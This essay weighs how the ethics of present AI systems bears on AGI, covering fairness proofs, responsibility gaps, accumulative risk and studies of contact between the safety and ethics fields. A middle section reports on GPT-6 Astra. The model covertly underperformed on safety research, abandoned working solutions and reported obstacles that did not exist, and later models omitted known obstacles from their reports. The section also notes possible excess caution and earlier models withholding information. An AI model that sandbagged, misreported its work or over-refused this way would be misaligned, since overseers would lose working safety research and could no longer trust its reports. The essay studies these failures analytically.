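These cases show that a technical safeguard can fail because of the people around it. The idea of a misspecified objective may still be useful, because Raji and Dobbe did not examine reward hacking, the problem on the list that best fits the flattering chatbot.

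*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues more directly against the fear of misspecified objectives, which it says presumes that the industry can get AI to carry out any clearly stated goal, when many products do not work. Michigan's MIDAS program wrongly flagged more than 20,000 unemployment claims as fraud, and one of the people accused went bankrupt. In Britain, a testing company used voice recognition to look for cheating in English exams and classed 97 per cent of the tests as suspicious. The government began cancelling visas without first checking whether the method worked.

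Raji and colleagues sorted 283 such cases from 2012 to 2021 by cause. Some products were built for impossible tasks, such as judging from a face whether someone is a criminal. Others had engineering faults, failed in conditions their makers hadn't expected, or lacked the abilities their sellers advertised. The researchers criticised AI ethicists as well as people who fear superintelligence. Debating how to balance a hiring program's accuracy against its fairness, for example, is premature if nobody has shown that the program can identify good employees.

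Bostrom's machine is a poor model of a machine that can't pursue any goal competently. Someone who studies MIDAS by asking whether its goal was subtly wrong may overlook bad data and missing tests, which is a good reason to ask first whether a product works. But the collection can't show how often AI fails, since the researchers selected cases in which it had failed.

Raji and colleagues also count the health algorithm among the failures, although it predicted costs well. It failed in that it didn't pick out the sickest patients, which is what hospitals wanted it for. They admit that "working" is hard to define, partly because a product can meet its maker's specification without solving the customer's problem. That gap between specification and purpose is a misspecified objective, so their own list includes a clear case of the fault that they thought presumed too much competence.

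The objection has also become weaker for general-purpose models since 2022. GPT-4o caused trouble in 2025 because it had learned to win approval too well, and a model that can launch a business can pursue a stated goal. The objection is still strong for cheap scoring and detection software, which a city may buy without testing. It also still comes up in discussion of advanced models. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) lists products that don't do what users expect among the risks of general-purpose AI, and Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) makes a similar complaint about the International AI Safety Report.

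### Lazar's defence of looking ahead

Critics also object to judging technology before it exists, a practice Lazar calls anticipatory ethics. Their moral objections are that ethicists who discuss powerful future AI support companies' marketing, distract people from present harms, and think so much about extinction that they have no advice for the more likely futures in which humanity survives. Critics also question what ethicists can know in advance, arguing that predictions about technology are often wrong and that forecasters tend to assume a machine's design determines its effects, whatever people do with it.

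Lazar accepts part of this criticism. He agrees that much of the theory of existential risk from AI assumes a superintelligence would kill everyone regardless of the society it arrived in. He proposes that ethicists stay within a "technological horizon", meaning the futures we can understand fairly well from today's AI and institutions, and ask what dangers and opportunities a plausible new ability would create, without trying to predict everything that will happen. For example, a few large technology companies will probably gain power if they control AI agents that act for millions of people. Ethicists can point this out without claiming that such agents are certain to succeed.

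In reply to the moral objections, he argues that describing what would follow from a new ability isn't advertising, and that ethicists can choose to study futures other than extinction. Future harms might also be worse than present ones, and somebody has to investigate whether they are. These replies are mostly convincing, although a company can still quote a conditional claim in its marketing and leave out the condition.

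Lazar's main example of success is the response to discrimination by machine learning. He says the harm has been smaller than readers of the research might have feared, because ethicists exposed the danger early, proposed remedies and opposed the worst uses. He may be right, but he gives no figures, and the fears may have been exaggerated. The health algorithm fits his account poorly, since programs like it were already scoring millions of patients when researchers discovered the bias. His example also concerns foresight about ordinary software, so it doesn't show that thinking about AGI helps.

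To extend his defence to AI that would transform every part of society, Lazar has to show that such AI is within the horizon. He thinks it probably is, because he sees a real chance that it will arrive within a decade, built by today's leading companies using designs similar to current ones. If he is wrong, by his own standard ethicists should mostly wait for better evidence.

However, this standard applies to forecasts, and Bostrom's story about smiles can be useful without being one. It shows the difference between a goal and the intention behind it, which would be just as clear if superintelligence were impossible. Using the story to predict how a real AGI will behave requires Lazar's horizon, or some other reason to think the real machine will resemble the imagined one, while using it to understand a chatbot requires evidence about the chatbot.

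Lazar's own remarks on superintelligence can be used in this second way. He argues that a superintelligence could be safe and aligned and still damage democracy, because citizens who relied on it to solve their problems might lose the ability to govern themselves. Suppose a town now lets a chatbot draft its planning rules, and the drafts are accurate and fair. An audit for errors and bias would find nothing wrong, but Lazar's argument gives the town a reason to check whether its officials and residents could still write and challenge such rules without the chatbot. The town could test this by having officials draft the next set themselves.

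## What the ethics of present systems gives to thinking about AGI

People who study present AI systems can check their ideas against court records, patients' files and the systems themselves. Whether their findings apply to AGI depends on the kind of finding. A mathematical proof covers every machine that meets its assumptions, however intelligent. A moral concept may need changes before it fits a machine that makes its own decisions, and one model's behaviour may not reliably predict the next model's.

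### A proof about fairness

The dispute between ProPublica and the maker of COMPAS over two standards of fairness led to a proof. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a program usually can't meet both standards if one group reoffends more often than the other. Her proof uses four quantities for each group:

- The base rate (p) is the share of people who reoffend.
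- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of "high-risk" labels that turn out to be correct. The maker wanted this to be the same for Black and white defendants.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders who get a high-risk label.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders who get a low-risk label. ProPublica objected that both error rates differed by race.

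One equation connects the four:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless every high-risk label is correct. The table gives an invented example in which, for both groups, 80 per cent of high-risk labels are correct and the program misses 20 per cent of reoffenders.

| | Group A | Group B |
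|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders with a high-risk label | 400 | 160 |
| All people with a high-risk label | 500 | 200 |
| Non-reoffenders with a high-risk label | 100 of 500 | 40 of 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The designers could lower group A's false positive rate to 5 per cent, but only with a trade-off. If the program still caught 400 reoffenders in group A, 94 per cent of its high-risk labels there would be correct, so the label would mean something different in each group. If the designers kept the share of correct labels at 80 per cent, the program could label only 125 people in group A as high-risk and would miss 400 of the 500 reoffenders.

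Chouldechova tested the point on the records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Within two years, 51 per cent of the Black defendants and 39 per cent of the white defendants reoffended. Because these rates differed and COMPAS roughly met its maker's standard, its error rates for the two groups had to differ too. Some critics said that ProPublica had set the cut-off for "high risk" too low, but a large difference in error rates remained at the higher cut-off they preferred.

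The proof doesn't show which standard is right. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and notes that the effect of an error depends on what a court does with the score. Suppose a court gives low-risk defendants one year in prison and high-risk defendants three. In the invented example, people who would not reoffend would then serve an average of 1.4 years in group A and 1.1 in group B. If a high score brought extra help instead of extra prison time, the same errors would favour group A.

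The proof does not depend on how the program works, so it applies to AGI too. But a better predictor would reduce the conflict. If 99 per cent of high-risk labels were correct and the program missed only 1 per cent of reoffenders, the false positive rates would be 1 per cent in group A and 0.25 per cent in group B. It is uncertain whether any system could predict human behaviour that well.

The proof shows that agreeing on a set of values isn't enough to give an AI those values. Everyone in a city might want a program to meet both standards, but no program could. The residents would also have to agree on which standard matters more, or on how much of one to give up for the other.

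Chouldechova mentions estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as wrongly labelling someone high-risk. In principle, designers could put a number from that range into a formula, and the program would then have a single consistent goal. So the proof doesn't rule out one agreed set of values, but people would have to agree on the number as well as the principles, and the range suggests they could disagree widely about the number.

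### Should an AI have a utility function?

A utility function gives every possible outcome a score, so a machine can rank any two of them. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) argues that no AI making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should have a utility function in the strict sense. Eckersley applies this to AGI in the subtitle, but the paper's examples include systems that allocate doctors' time and programs that assess criminal defendants.

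Eckersley relies mainly on population ethics, the study of how good outcomes are when both the number of people and their welfare can vary. The simplest result he uses comes from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. The table illustrates it with invented welfare scores, where 100 means a superb life and 1 to 3 means a life barely worth living.

| World | Who lives in it | Why it seems at least as good as the world above |
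|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million people at 100 | |
| 2 | The same people at 101, plus 1 billion others at 1 | The first million gain, and the others have lives worth living |
| 3 | As many people as in World 2, all at 2 | It is perfectly equal, and average welfare is higher |
| 4 | As many people as in World 3, all at 3 | Everyone is better off |

These steps imply that World 4 is better than World 1. Yet many people also believe that a population with superb lives can be at least as good as any number of people whose lives are barely worth living. The four judgements form a cycle, and numerical scores can't be ranked in a cycle, so any utility function must conflict with at least one of them.

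Eckersley considers several responses. Designers could let a machine learn its values from people, but any complete ranking of outcomes it ends up with will still break one of the principles. They could also accept that World 4 is better, as some philosophers do. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build that answer into a machine while there is so little agreement about it.

Eckersley would instead make the machine uncertain. It could leave some pairs of worlds unranked. Any three of the four comparisons would settle the last, so it would have to leave at least two open. Or it could give each judgement a probability. At least one of the four must be false in any consistent ranking, so their chances of being false must add up to at least 100 per cent, and at least one must have a chance of 25 per cent or more. A machine that couldn't decide might ask a person, do nothing or choose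 at random. Eckersley admits that none of these is ideal, and doing nothing can itself violate a principle.

He also suspects that powerful machines would be less dangerous if they were uncertain about their goals. A machine that is sure of its goal has a reason to disempower anyone who might interfere. He conjectures that an uncertain machine would disempower only people who probably threatened a wide range of objectives. That exception may be very large, since a person who can switch a machine off threatens almost any objective it might have.

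Eckersley cites Chouldechova's proof, and a similar one by Kleinberg and colleagues, as a sign that fairness also produces impossibility results. This links the two debates, but only weakly. The fairness conflict depends on base rates, shrinks as predictions improve, and can be written as a single formula once someone has chosen the weights. The conflict in population ethics has none of these features, so that conflict, not the fairness one, supports his case against utility functions. It comes from a branch of philosophy that had nothing to do with AI. When *On Controllability of AI* (2020) discussed Eckersley's paper, it quoted his account of population ethics.

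### Who is to blame when a machine learns?

The responsibility gap began as a problem about ordinary machines. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose. A normal machine comes with a manual. If the machine behaves as the manual describes, its operator is responsible for the results; otherwise the manufacturer is.

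A machine that learns after leaving the factory doesn't fit this scheme. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office building leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. The delay also wasn't a defect in the usual sense, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

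Matthias describes a gradual loss of control, from programmers who write every line themselves to designers who let software evolve, and concludes that the responsibility gap is "ever-widening". The encyclopedia entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises the view as holding that the less people can directly control a technology, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it.

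But a person can be responsible for starting something unpredictable. A firework company doesn't know where each spark will land, but we would still blame it for setting up beside a hay barn. Matthias partly accepts this. He says a lift maker might be at fault for not warning its customers, but he treats that as a separate question and suggests there might be no safer lift to sell. For most present systems, the firework example seems to answer his argument well enough, because the makers know roughly what can go wrong. It works less well for a machine that could do a kind of harm nobody had thought of.

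Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines a more advanced machine, an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or to frighten others. Sparrow believes that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He finds that neither the programmers, the commanding officer nor the machine itself can satisfactorily be held responsible, and concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, start from the same assumptions about just war but defend some uses of killer robots, and deny that responsibility is the crucial question.

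Nobody would blame the lift, so the only question is whether any person had enough control over it. The aircraft, however, acts for reasons of its own, so it could be blamed itself. Sparrow expects even very advanced AI to fall in a "grey area" between machines whose behaviour others determine and full moral agents, because it is hard to see how anyone could hold it responsible.

If that is right, greater autonomy widens the gap only up to a point. A machine that could understand that it had done wrong, and deserve blame, would itself be responsible, which would close the gap. High intelligence alone might not make a machine responsible in this way. Matthias's account also leaves out that intelligence can give people more control. A passenger could not have told his lift about an urgent meeting, but he could tell a general-purpose model, which might well act on it.

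According to Matthias, calling people responsible may mean that they should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs, or that they are a proper target for reactions such as resentment and praise. An AGI might fit the first meaning much better than the second. Suppose an AGI runs a city's water supply and cuts off a district overnight to protect a reservoir. It could send every household a clear explanation by morning, but fining it would be pointless, and resenting it might be too. The residents could still ask who gave it control of the valves without a manual override.

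The most useful question this debate offers to people thinking about AGI is what each person knew and could have prevented. The texts in Graham's study tended to be about whether a conscious machine would be responsible for its actions, which nobody knows how to answer. The question about people is easier, and it can be asked before the machine exists. But the idea did not come only from present systems, because Sparrow's argument that his problem would arise relied partly on forecasts by writers such as Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec that machines would match or exceed human abilities.

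### How present problems could affect later ones

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argue that the two sets of concerns are connected. They say people worried about the long term should pay attention to the present because today's research directions, policies and collaborations could greatly affect what happens later. People who work on present problems could also use the forecasting and contingency planning of those who focus on the long term.

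This argument holds even if present and future problems differ. A government might set up an office to investigate AI failures after a scandal over welfare software. If a far more capable model did something alarming ten years later, the office would already have investigators, a legal right to demand documents and a contact at every large AI company, all of which would help even if the new failure looked nothing like the old one.

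Early choices can also do damage. If the office's staff know only how to check for biased scores, they might approve a dangerous model because it treats everyone equally. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* claims that present policies could affect long-term outcomes. That is a good reason to care about present policies, but it doesn't show which ones would help.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* connects the two debates more directly, through an accumulative risk that doesn't require AGI. Kasirzadeh illustrates this risk with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, and hackers use household devices to attack power grids. Governments watch almost everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents.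 Markets crash, people who no longer trust what they hear riot, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

In one account of AI risk, many separate systems each weaken one part of society, and each weakness makes the others harder to repair. This differs from a sudden takeover by one superintelligence. The account draws on research into power cuts and financial crashes, where a local failure can overload neighbouring parts of the system and spread.

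An obvious objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that none was as interconnected as ours, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted the whole world. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread everywhere, but most of the disruption was temporary, and Kasirzadeh doesn't explain what would stop the survivors in her scenario from rebuilding. It's also hard to tell how much the earlier harms contribute, since a blackout across three continents would be a disaster even for a society that hadn't suffered them.

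She acknowledges that researchers don't yet know how to identify the critical thresholds or calculate the risk, and hopes that computer simulations will help. She also sees no inherent reason to find her hypothesis less plausible than the sudden kind. That may be true, but it doesn't show that either hypothesis is likely.

The scenario is about existential risk rather than AGI, but it matters for AGI because a weakened society would cope badly with a dangerous machine. If officials have to tell the public that a model has escaped its developers' control, they will need people to believe them. Someone who fears only a sudden takeover therefore has a reason to worry now about convincing fakes that erode this trust, even if the rest of Kasirzadeh's chain of events never happens. Her proposals for government address both risks, with separate bodies that watch for growing damage in each sector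 and share what they find, and central oversight of the most advanced AI.

### Problems that appear only in stronger models

A more capable model may have a fault that earlier models didn't show, and studying those models would give no warning of it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained for very long tasks, whose persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use, the company reports, it saw new kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed. It paused access and built new tests.

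A clearer case came in November, when OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did worse work on safety research without disclosing it. Researchers had noticed it abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. One project, an attempt to measure sabotage by AI models, made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

To test this, OpenAI gave Astra pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like capabilities research, which aims to make AI more powerful. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in the safety version and about 16 per cent in the capabilities version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap, according to the extracts Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6 Astra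 Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, gives the gap that remained as the researchers left out more of the model's attempts:

| Attempts included | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All | 6 |
| No open refusals | 5 |
| Also none in which the model's written reasoning showed a decision to withhold help secretly | 4.7 |
| Also none in which its reasoning showed even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

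The last row suggests that ethical doubt contributed to the gap, but doesn't prove it. If doubt tends to come up on difficult tasks, and more often in the safety version, leaving out those attempts would shrink the gap whatever its cause. Telling Astra to be careful made the gap 50 per cent larger, which is stronger evidence. OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research and thought excessive caution was the simplest explanation, but it could not rule out motives that the written reasoning didn't reveal.

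The result is a serious problem for predicting a stronger model's behaviour by extending a trend. Someone who had tested only Sol would have found almost no trend to extend. Finding no gap in Sol was a good reason to trust it with safety research, but turned out to be a poor guide to whether Astra could be trusted.

Yet the behaviour wasn't completely new. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* said that the most common failures of deployed models involved simple deception, such as pretending to have finished a task. In controlled tests, an older model, o3, deliberately withheld or distorted relevant information 13 per cent of the time, and special training reduced this to 0.4 per cent. OpenAI said it had no evidence that deployed models could suddenly begin seriously harmful scheming, but expected the potential for it to grow as models took on more complex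 tasks. A reader of that report could have predicted that later models would sometimes hide poor work, but would have found it much harder to predict that they would do so more often when the work was about safety.

People who think about advanced AI came closer on that point. Mowshowitz notes that Redwood Research and the British government's AI Security Institute, among others, had already worried that models might sabotage safety research. They were right to look for it. But the usual fear is that a model would do this to protect its own goals, while Astra may simply have disliked tasks that resembled misuse. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, thought that safety work resembles what models learn to refuse, but not closely enough for them to refuse openly. Part of that explanation is familiar from current chatbots, which sometimes refuse harmless requests.

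The training also had a familiar flaw, a misspecified objective. IT之家 reports that, on one test, one of the automatic graders rated secret withholding above both open refusal and complete work. OpenAI couldn't establish that this caused the gap.

It is also unclear whether Astra's greater ability caused the problem. Astra and Sol differ in training as well as ability, and the gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during one stage of Astra's training. Removing the changes that one set of training data had made to the model eliminated the gap, but this is not a normal way to build a model and did not settle the cause. If training was responsible, a weaker model trained the same way might have had the same problem. Two models are also too few to show whether the problem appears suddenly at some level of ability or develops gradually.

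According to extracts in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's next two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. This makes the water-supply example look optimistic, because an AGI's explanation would be of little use to the residents if it left out problems the AGI knew about.

The objection that future models may have new faults weakens some lessons more than others. Chouldechova's equation will hold for any future model, and an office that can investigate failures becomes more valuable if failures are hard to predict. Finding a fault in a present model still shows that AI can have that fault. The objection is strongest against reassurance, because failing to find a fault in present models is weak evidence about a model that nobody has built yet.

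Methods may also carry over better than results. Researchers who study discrimination have long sent employers identical job applications under different names to see who gets an interview. OpenAI's test of Astra worked in much the same way, but varied the label on the research instead of the applicant's name. Nothing suggests that OpenAI took the idea from those studies, though they could have supplied it. Researchers can use the method without knowing what an employer or a model is thinking, and they can repeat it on each new model instead of assuming that the last result still holds.

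## How much the two research literatures interact

Single cases, such as OpenAI's test of Astra, can't show how often ideas cross from one debate to the other. Two recent studies measured contact between the AI safety and AI ethics fields on a larger scale. One measured co-authorship, and the other examined whether papers in each field discuss the other field's arguments.

### Who writes with whom

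In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to discard papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. Each paper's score was the share of its matching terms that came from the safety list, so a paper with three safety terms and one ethics term scored 0.75. They scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers.

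The researchers then built a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these papers, and linked any two who had co-written one. Of these links, 83.1 per cent joined people from the same field. With two fields of similar size, random pairing would put about half the links within a field, so the fields appear largely separate.

Some of this separation comes from the method. When two people write a paper together, its terms count towards both scores, which pushes co-authors into the same field. Someone who has used only safety terms can't have written with someone who has used only ethics terms, because their joint paper's terms would be on both records. If the network contained only specialists, as Roytburg and Miller's description of the result suggests, the figure would have been 100 per cent. The links between fields must come from people with mixed records, who made up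 51 per cent of the network.

To check that chance didn't explain the result, Roytburg and Miller randomly reassigned the field labels many times without changing the network, and measured again. The network was much more divided with the real labels than with the shuffled ones. But shuffling also removes the built-in similarity between co-authors' labels, so this check can't show how much of the difference that similarity explains. A fairer test would classify each pair of authors using only the papers they did not write together.

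The second measure was the number of co-authorship steps between two researchers. Two people who have written together are one step apart, and two who only share a co-author are two steps apart. Among pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9 per cent were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were shuffled. The table also gives the figures for pairs within each field.

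| Steps allowed | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At five co-authorship steps, an ethics researcher was more likely to be connected to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. The ethics field is itself loosely connected, so describing the two fields as closed camps is too simple. At seven steps, the difference between cross-field pairs and the average for pairs within a field was no longer statistically significant. Even five steps is very weak contact, since few people know what their co-authors' co-authors are working on.

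Roytburg and Miller stress in their abstract that 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the bridging connections between the fields. Their main results are about authors, and the 1 per cent with the most co-authors were on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between the fields. With shuffled labels the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so most of this concentration has nothing to do with safety and ethics and is not strong evidence of a divide. A few people have a great many co-authors, and the shortest route between almost any two groups tends to run through them.

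Another check kept each person's number of co-authors but changed who those co-authors were. The figure fell to 38.3 per cent, so who works with whom matters, even though the field labels add little. The claim that the connection between the fields is fragile needs the same caution. After the researchers removed the 100 best-connected people, the share of paths through the top 1 per cent fell to zero, but it did so with shuffled labels too.

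### Who discusses whose arguments

Co-authorship doesn't capture what researchers learn by reading each other's work. In a study revised in October 2026, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh came closer to measuring this across 3,555 papers. They gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. "Engagement" is how directly it discusses the other field's positions or the tensions between the fields, and "integration" is how far it brings the concerns of both into one framework. They counted 3 and 4 as high, which gives four combinations of high and low scores. The table leaves out 19 papers without full text.

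| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

In one example of coexistence, a project asked members of the public how a language model should behave and used their answers to align it. This combined public participation, a common concern in ethics, with a safety method, but the researchers hardly discussed what either field thinks of the other. An example of confrontation is the complaint that fears of losing control presume AI works better than it does. Prunkl and Whittlestone's 2020 paper, which Graham cited, is an example of bridging, which makes up less than 2 per cent of the papers.

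The language model GPT-6 Luna scored the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then scored 272 of them themselves. These were all 172 papers that the model had initially placed in one of the three rarer modes, plus 100 chosen at random from those it had classed as disengaged. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where their scores differed from the model's, they read its reasons and changed their own score if the reasons convinced them, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. The higher figures are therefore not an independent check on the model's scores, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had seen its reasons.

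The researchers also checked only 100 of the more than 3,300 papers classified as disengaged, so the model may have misclassified some of the rest. This probably doesn't change the main result, because about nine in ten papers would still be disengaged even if the true number in the rarer modes were twice as high.

A paper rated "disengaged" may still draw on the other field, however. The model's instructions were to give a safety paper on fairness the lowest engagement score unless it addressed ethicists' positions or the relationship between the fields. A safety paper that borrows a useful idea from ethics and cites it in one line would therefore probably count as disengaged. Such borrowing could be fairly common, because 25 per cent of ethics papers and 40 per cent of safety papers referred to the other field at least once, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found most of these references superficial.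 They also left out work published under the name "sociotechnical AI safety", which tries to bring social science into safety research, and this may have lowered the count of bridging papers.

Safety papers mention ethics more often than ethics papers mention safety, but those that go further tend to place ethical concerns beside their own with little discussion. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely to reject the other field's approach outright (26 ethics papers and 6 safety papers). These numbers are small, but the difference is statistically significant and fits Baum's account of the backlash after 2014.

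### Where the fields meet

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also sorted the papers by the risks they discuss and the remedies they propose. The risks discussed mostly or only in ethics papers included facial recognition, software that manages workers, data collection without consent, and the lack of a way to appeal automated decisions. Almost all the papers that proposed involving affected people in design were also ethics papers. The risks discussed mostly or only in safety papers included catastrophic risk, hidden "backdoors" in models, AI systems that improve themselves, and secret cooperation between AI agents. Only safety papers discussed what the world might be like after AGI.

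Many topics appeared in both fields, usually with a different emphasis.

| Shared topic | Emphasis in ethics | Emphasis in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable benchmarks | Do the tests reveal unfair results? | Do they reveal weak performance or dangerous abilities? |
| Governance | Who is liable for harm? | Will the system stay reliable throughout its use? |
| Training data | Where did it come from, and who owns it? | What does the model memorise, and how well does it cope with new cases? |
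| Changing conditions | Does a fair program stay fair? | Does an accurate program stay accurate? |
| Openly released models | Who is accountable for them? | How might people misuse them? |

The two literatures interacted mainly over value alignment. About 31 per cent of bridging papers and the same share of confrontation papers proposed work on moral reasoning, compared with 10 per cent of disengaged papers. For methods that teach a system what people want, the figures were 25 per cent for bridging papers, 38 per cent for confrontation papers and 10 per cent for disengaged papers. Bridging papers typically apply a safety method to an ethical question, for example by training a model to follow written principles and asking whose principles they should be. Confrontation papers often deny that anyone can combine the values of people who deeply disagree into a single target.

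Contact between the two literatures almost never involved technical robustness, meaning whether a system still works when its inputs are unusual or someone tampers with them. About 20 per cent of disengaged papers were on this subject. At the same rate, 12 of the 59 bridging papers would have been, but none were, and nor were any confrontation papers. This may partly reflect the scoring, because the model was instructed that combining a fairness measure with a robustness technique was not enough to count as integration. But people who work on robustness also have little reason to discuss the other field, since an engineer can stop a car from misreading a road sign with a sticker on it without deciding whose values the car should serve.

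Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose five projects for bringing the fields together:

- Agree on what tests of AI systems can and cannot prove.
- Study how safeguards interfere with each other. Some methods of reducing toxic language, for example, have made models biased against marginalised groups.
- Work out how openly to release models, considering both misuse and the power of the companies that control closed ones.
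- Study whether many AI systems can be unsafe together even if each is safe alone.
- Give the public and independent auditors more oversight of companies that are racing each other.

The first two look the most promising. About three-quarters of the papers in the rarer modes, from both fields, already questioned what would count as good evidence that a system is safe, so researchers wouldn't have to agree about AGI before starting. The second has practical benefits for both sides, since someone who adds a safeguard without checking for side effects may cause the harm that a colleague is trying to prevent. Only six papers in the rarer modes discussed the safety of many systems together. The topic may be neglected, or few people may have found a useful way to study it.

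### What researchers say about the barriers

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 experts in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 on the narrower topic of research with human participants, such as experiments, interviews and fieldwork. All groups of researchers valued such research more than they practised it. Researchers who study AI in its social setting preferred these methods to alternatives such as automated tests more strongly than technical researchers did. Technical researchers also collaborated across disciplines the least.

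Practical obstacles mattered more than disagreement about goals. Respondents rated lack of time as the biggest barrier, followed by lack of funding. One interviewee said a computational paper cost less than $1,000, while another had to abandon a $300,000 study of people working with AI after losing a grant. A student said their adviser cared only about better benchmark scores and reaching AGI. The student planned to fit social questions into a thesis that would still look like ordinary AI research.

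These accounts suggest that influence may leave no trace in published work, so counting papers could miss it. For example, a safety researcher could read a study of how chatbots affect lonely people and decide that safety tests need similar evidence, but still run another automated benchmark because the budget covers nothing else.

Bo and colleagues recruited respondents mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists to bring these communities together. Researchers who see no point in such contact were less likely to attend, so the research community as a whole may be more divided than the sample. But 77 of the 93 respondents identified with more than one research area, so it is doubtful that every researcher belongs to one field or the other.

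### From fields to debates

Shared topics do not by themselves show that one field influenced the other, because both may have reached them independently or taken them from a third field. Obermeyer and colleagues traced the health algorithm's bias to a badly chosen target without citing any work on AGI, and people in both fields use Goodhart's law, which comes from economics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the texts of the two fields have become more similar over time, mainly because safety papers have moved towards ethics. They suggest that the fields may be converging, but also that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound alike.

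Citations would reveal some of the influence that co-authorship misses. Philosophers, for example, often write alone, so a co-authorship network can't show how the books they read influenced them. But people cite work for many reasons, and a citation is an imperfect sign that an author has taken in an idea, which is why Roytburg and Miller decided against using citations. *Four Years of FAccT* (2022) did use them to map research at a leading ethics conference. It found one group of papers on fairness and another, with weaker ties to the rest, on explaining models.

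A bigger problem for testing Graham's claim is that both studies compare research fields, and much of what they count as safety has little to do with AGI. *Whose Safety?* checks Roytburg and Miller's data against a narrower definition of safety, covering the alignment, misuse and loss of control of highly capable systems. Only 27.3 per cent of the 1,882 safety papers that could be matched met this definition. Another 31.0 per cent were about the reliability of ordinary systems, and 32.1 per cent were general machine learning. Even by the narrower definition, few papers address the central fears about AGI. Of the 2,182 safety papers that *Whose Safety?* analyses, only 28 were mainly about keeping control of AI, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risks.

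The safety papers in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection are similarly mixed. The most common risk, poor choices by engineers designing a model, appeared in 282 papers, while AI that improves itself appeared in 37. Both studies also have limited coverage. Roytburg and Miller left out journals, where philosophers publish much of their work, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the papers they collected may not reflect discussion on forums such as LessWrong, where much of the argument about AGI takes place.

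The studies show that people in the two fields seldom write together and very seldom discuss each other's positions at length. This makes it less likely that the AI and AGI debates influence each other in these two ways. They may still influence each other in other ways, and the studies provide very little evidence about influence within a single field.

### A study that could detect transmission

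A better study would sort arguments instead of papers or people. Readers would mark each passage as concerning either a system in use or AGI, so that one article could count toward both debates. The collection would need to include philosophy journals and online forums, and to start well before *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014.

Researchers could then choose perhaps fifty ideas, such as reward hacking or the conflict between standards of fairness, and find where each one first appeared in each debate. They would read the citations in context and ask the later authors where they got the idea. This could distinguish borrowed ideas from those developed independently, although people forget their sources and sometimes prefer to believe they came up with an idea themselves.

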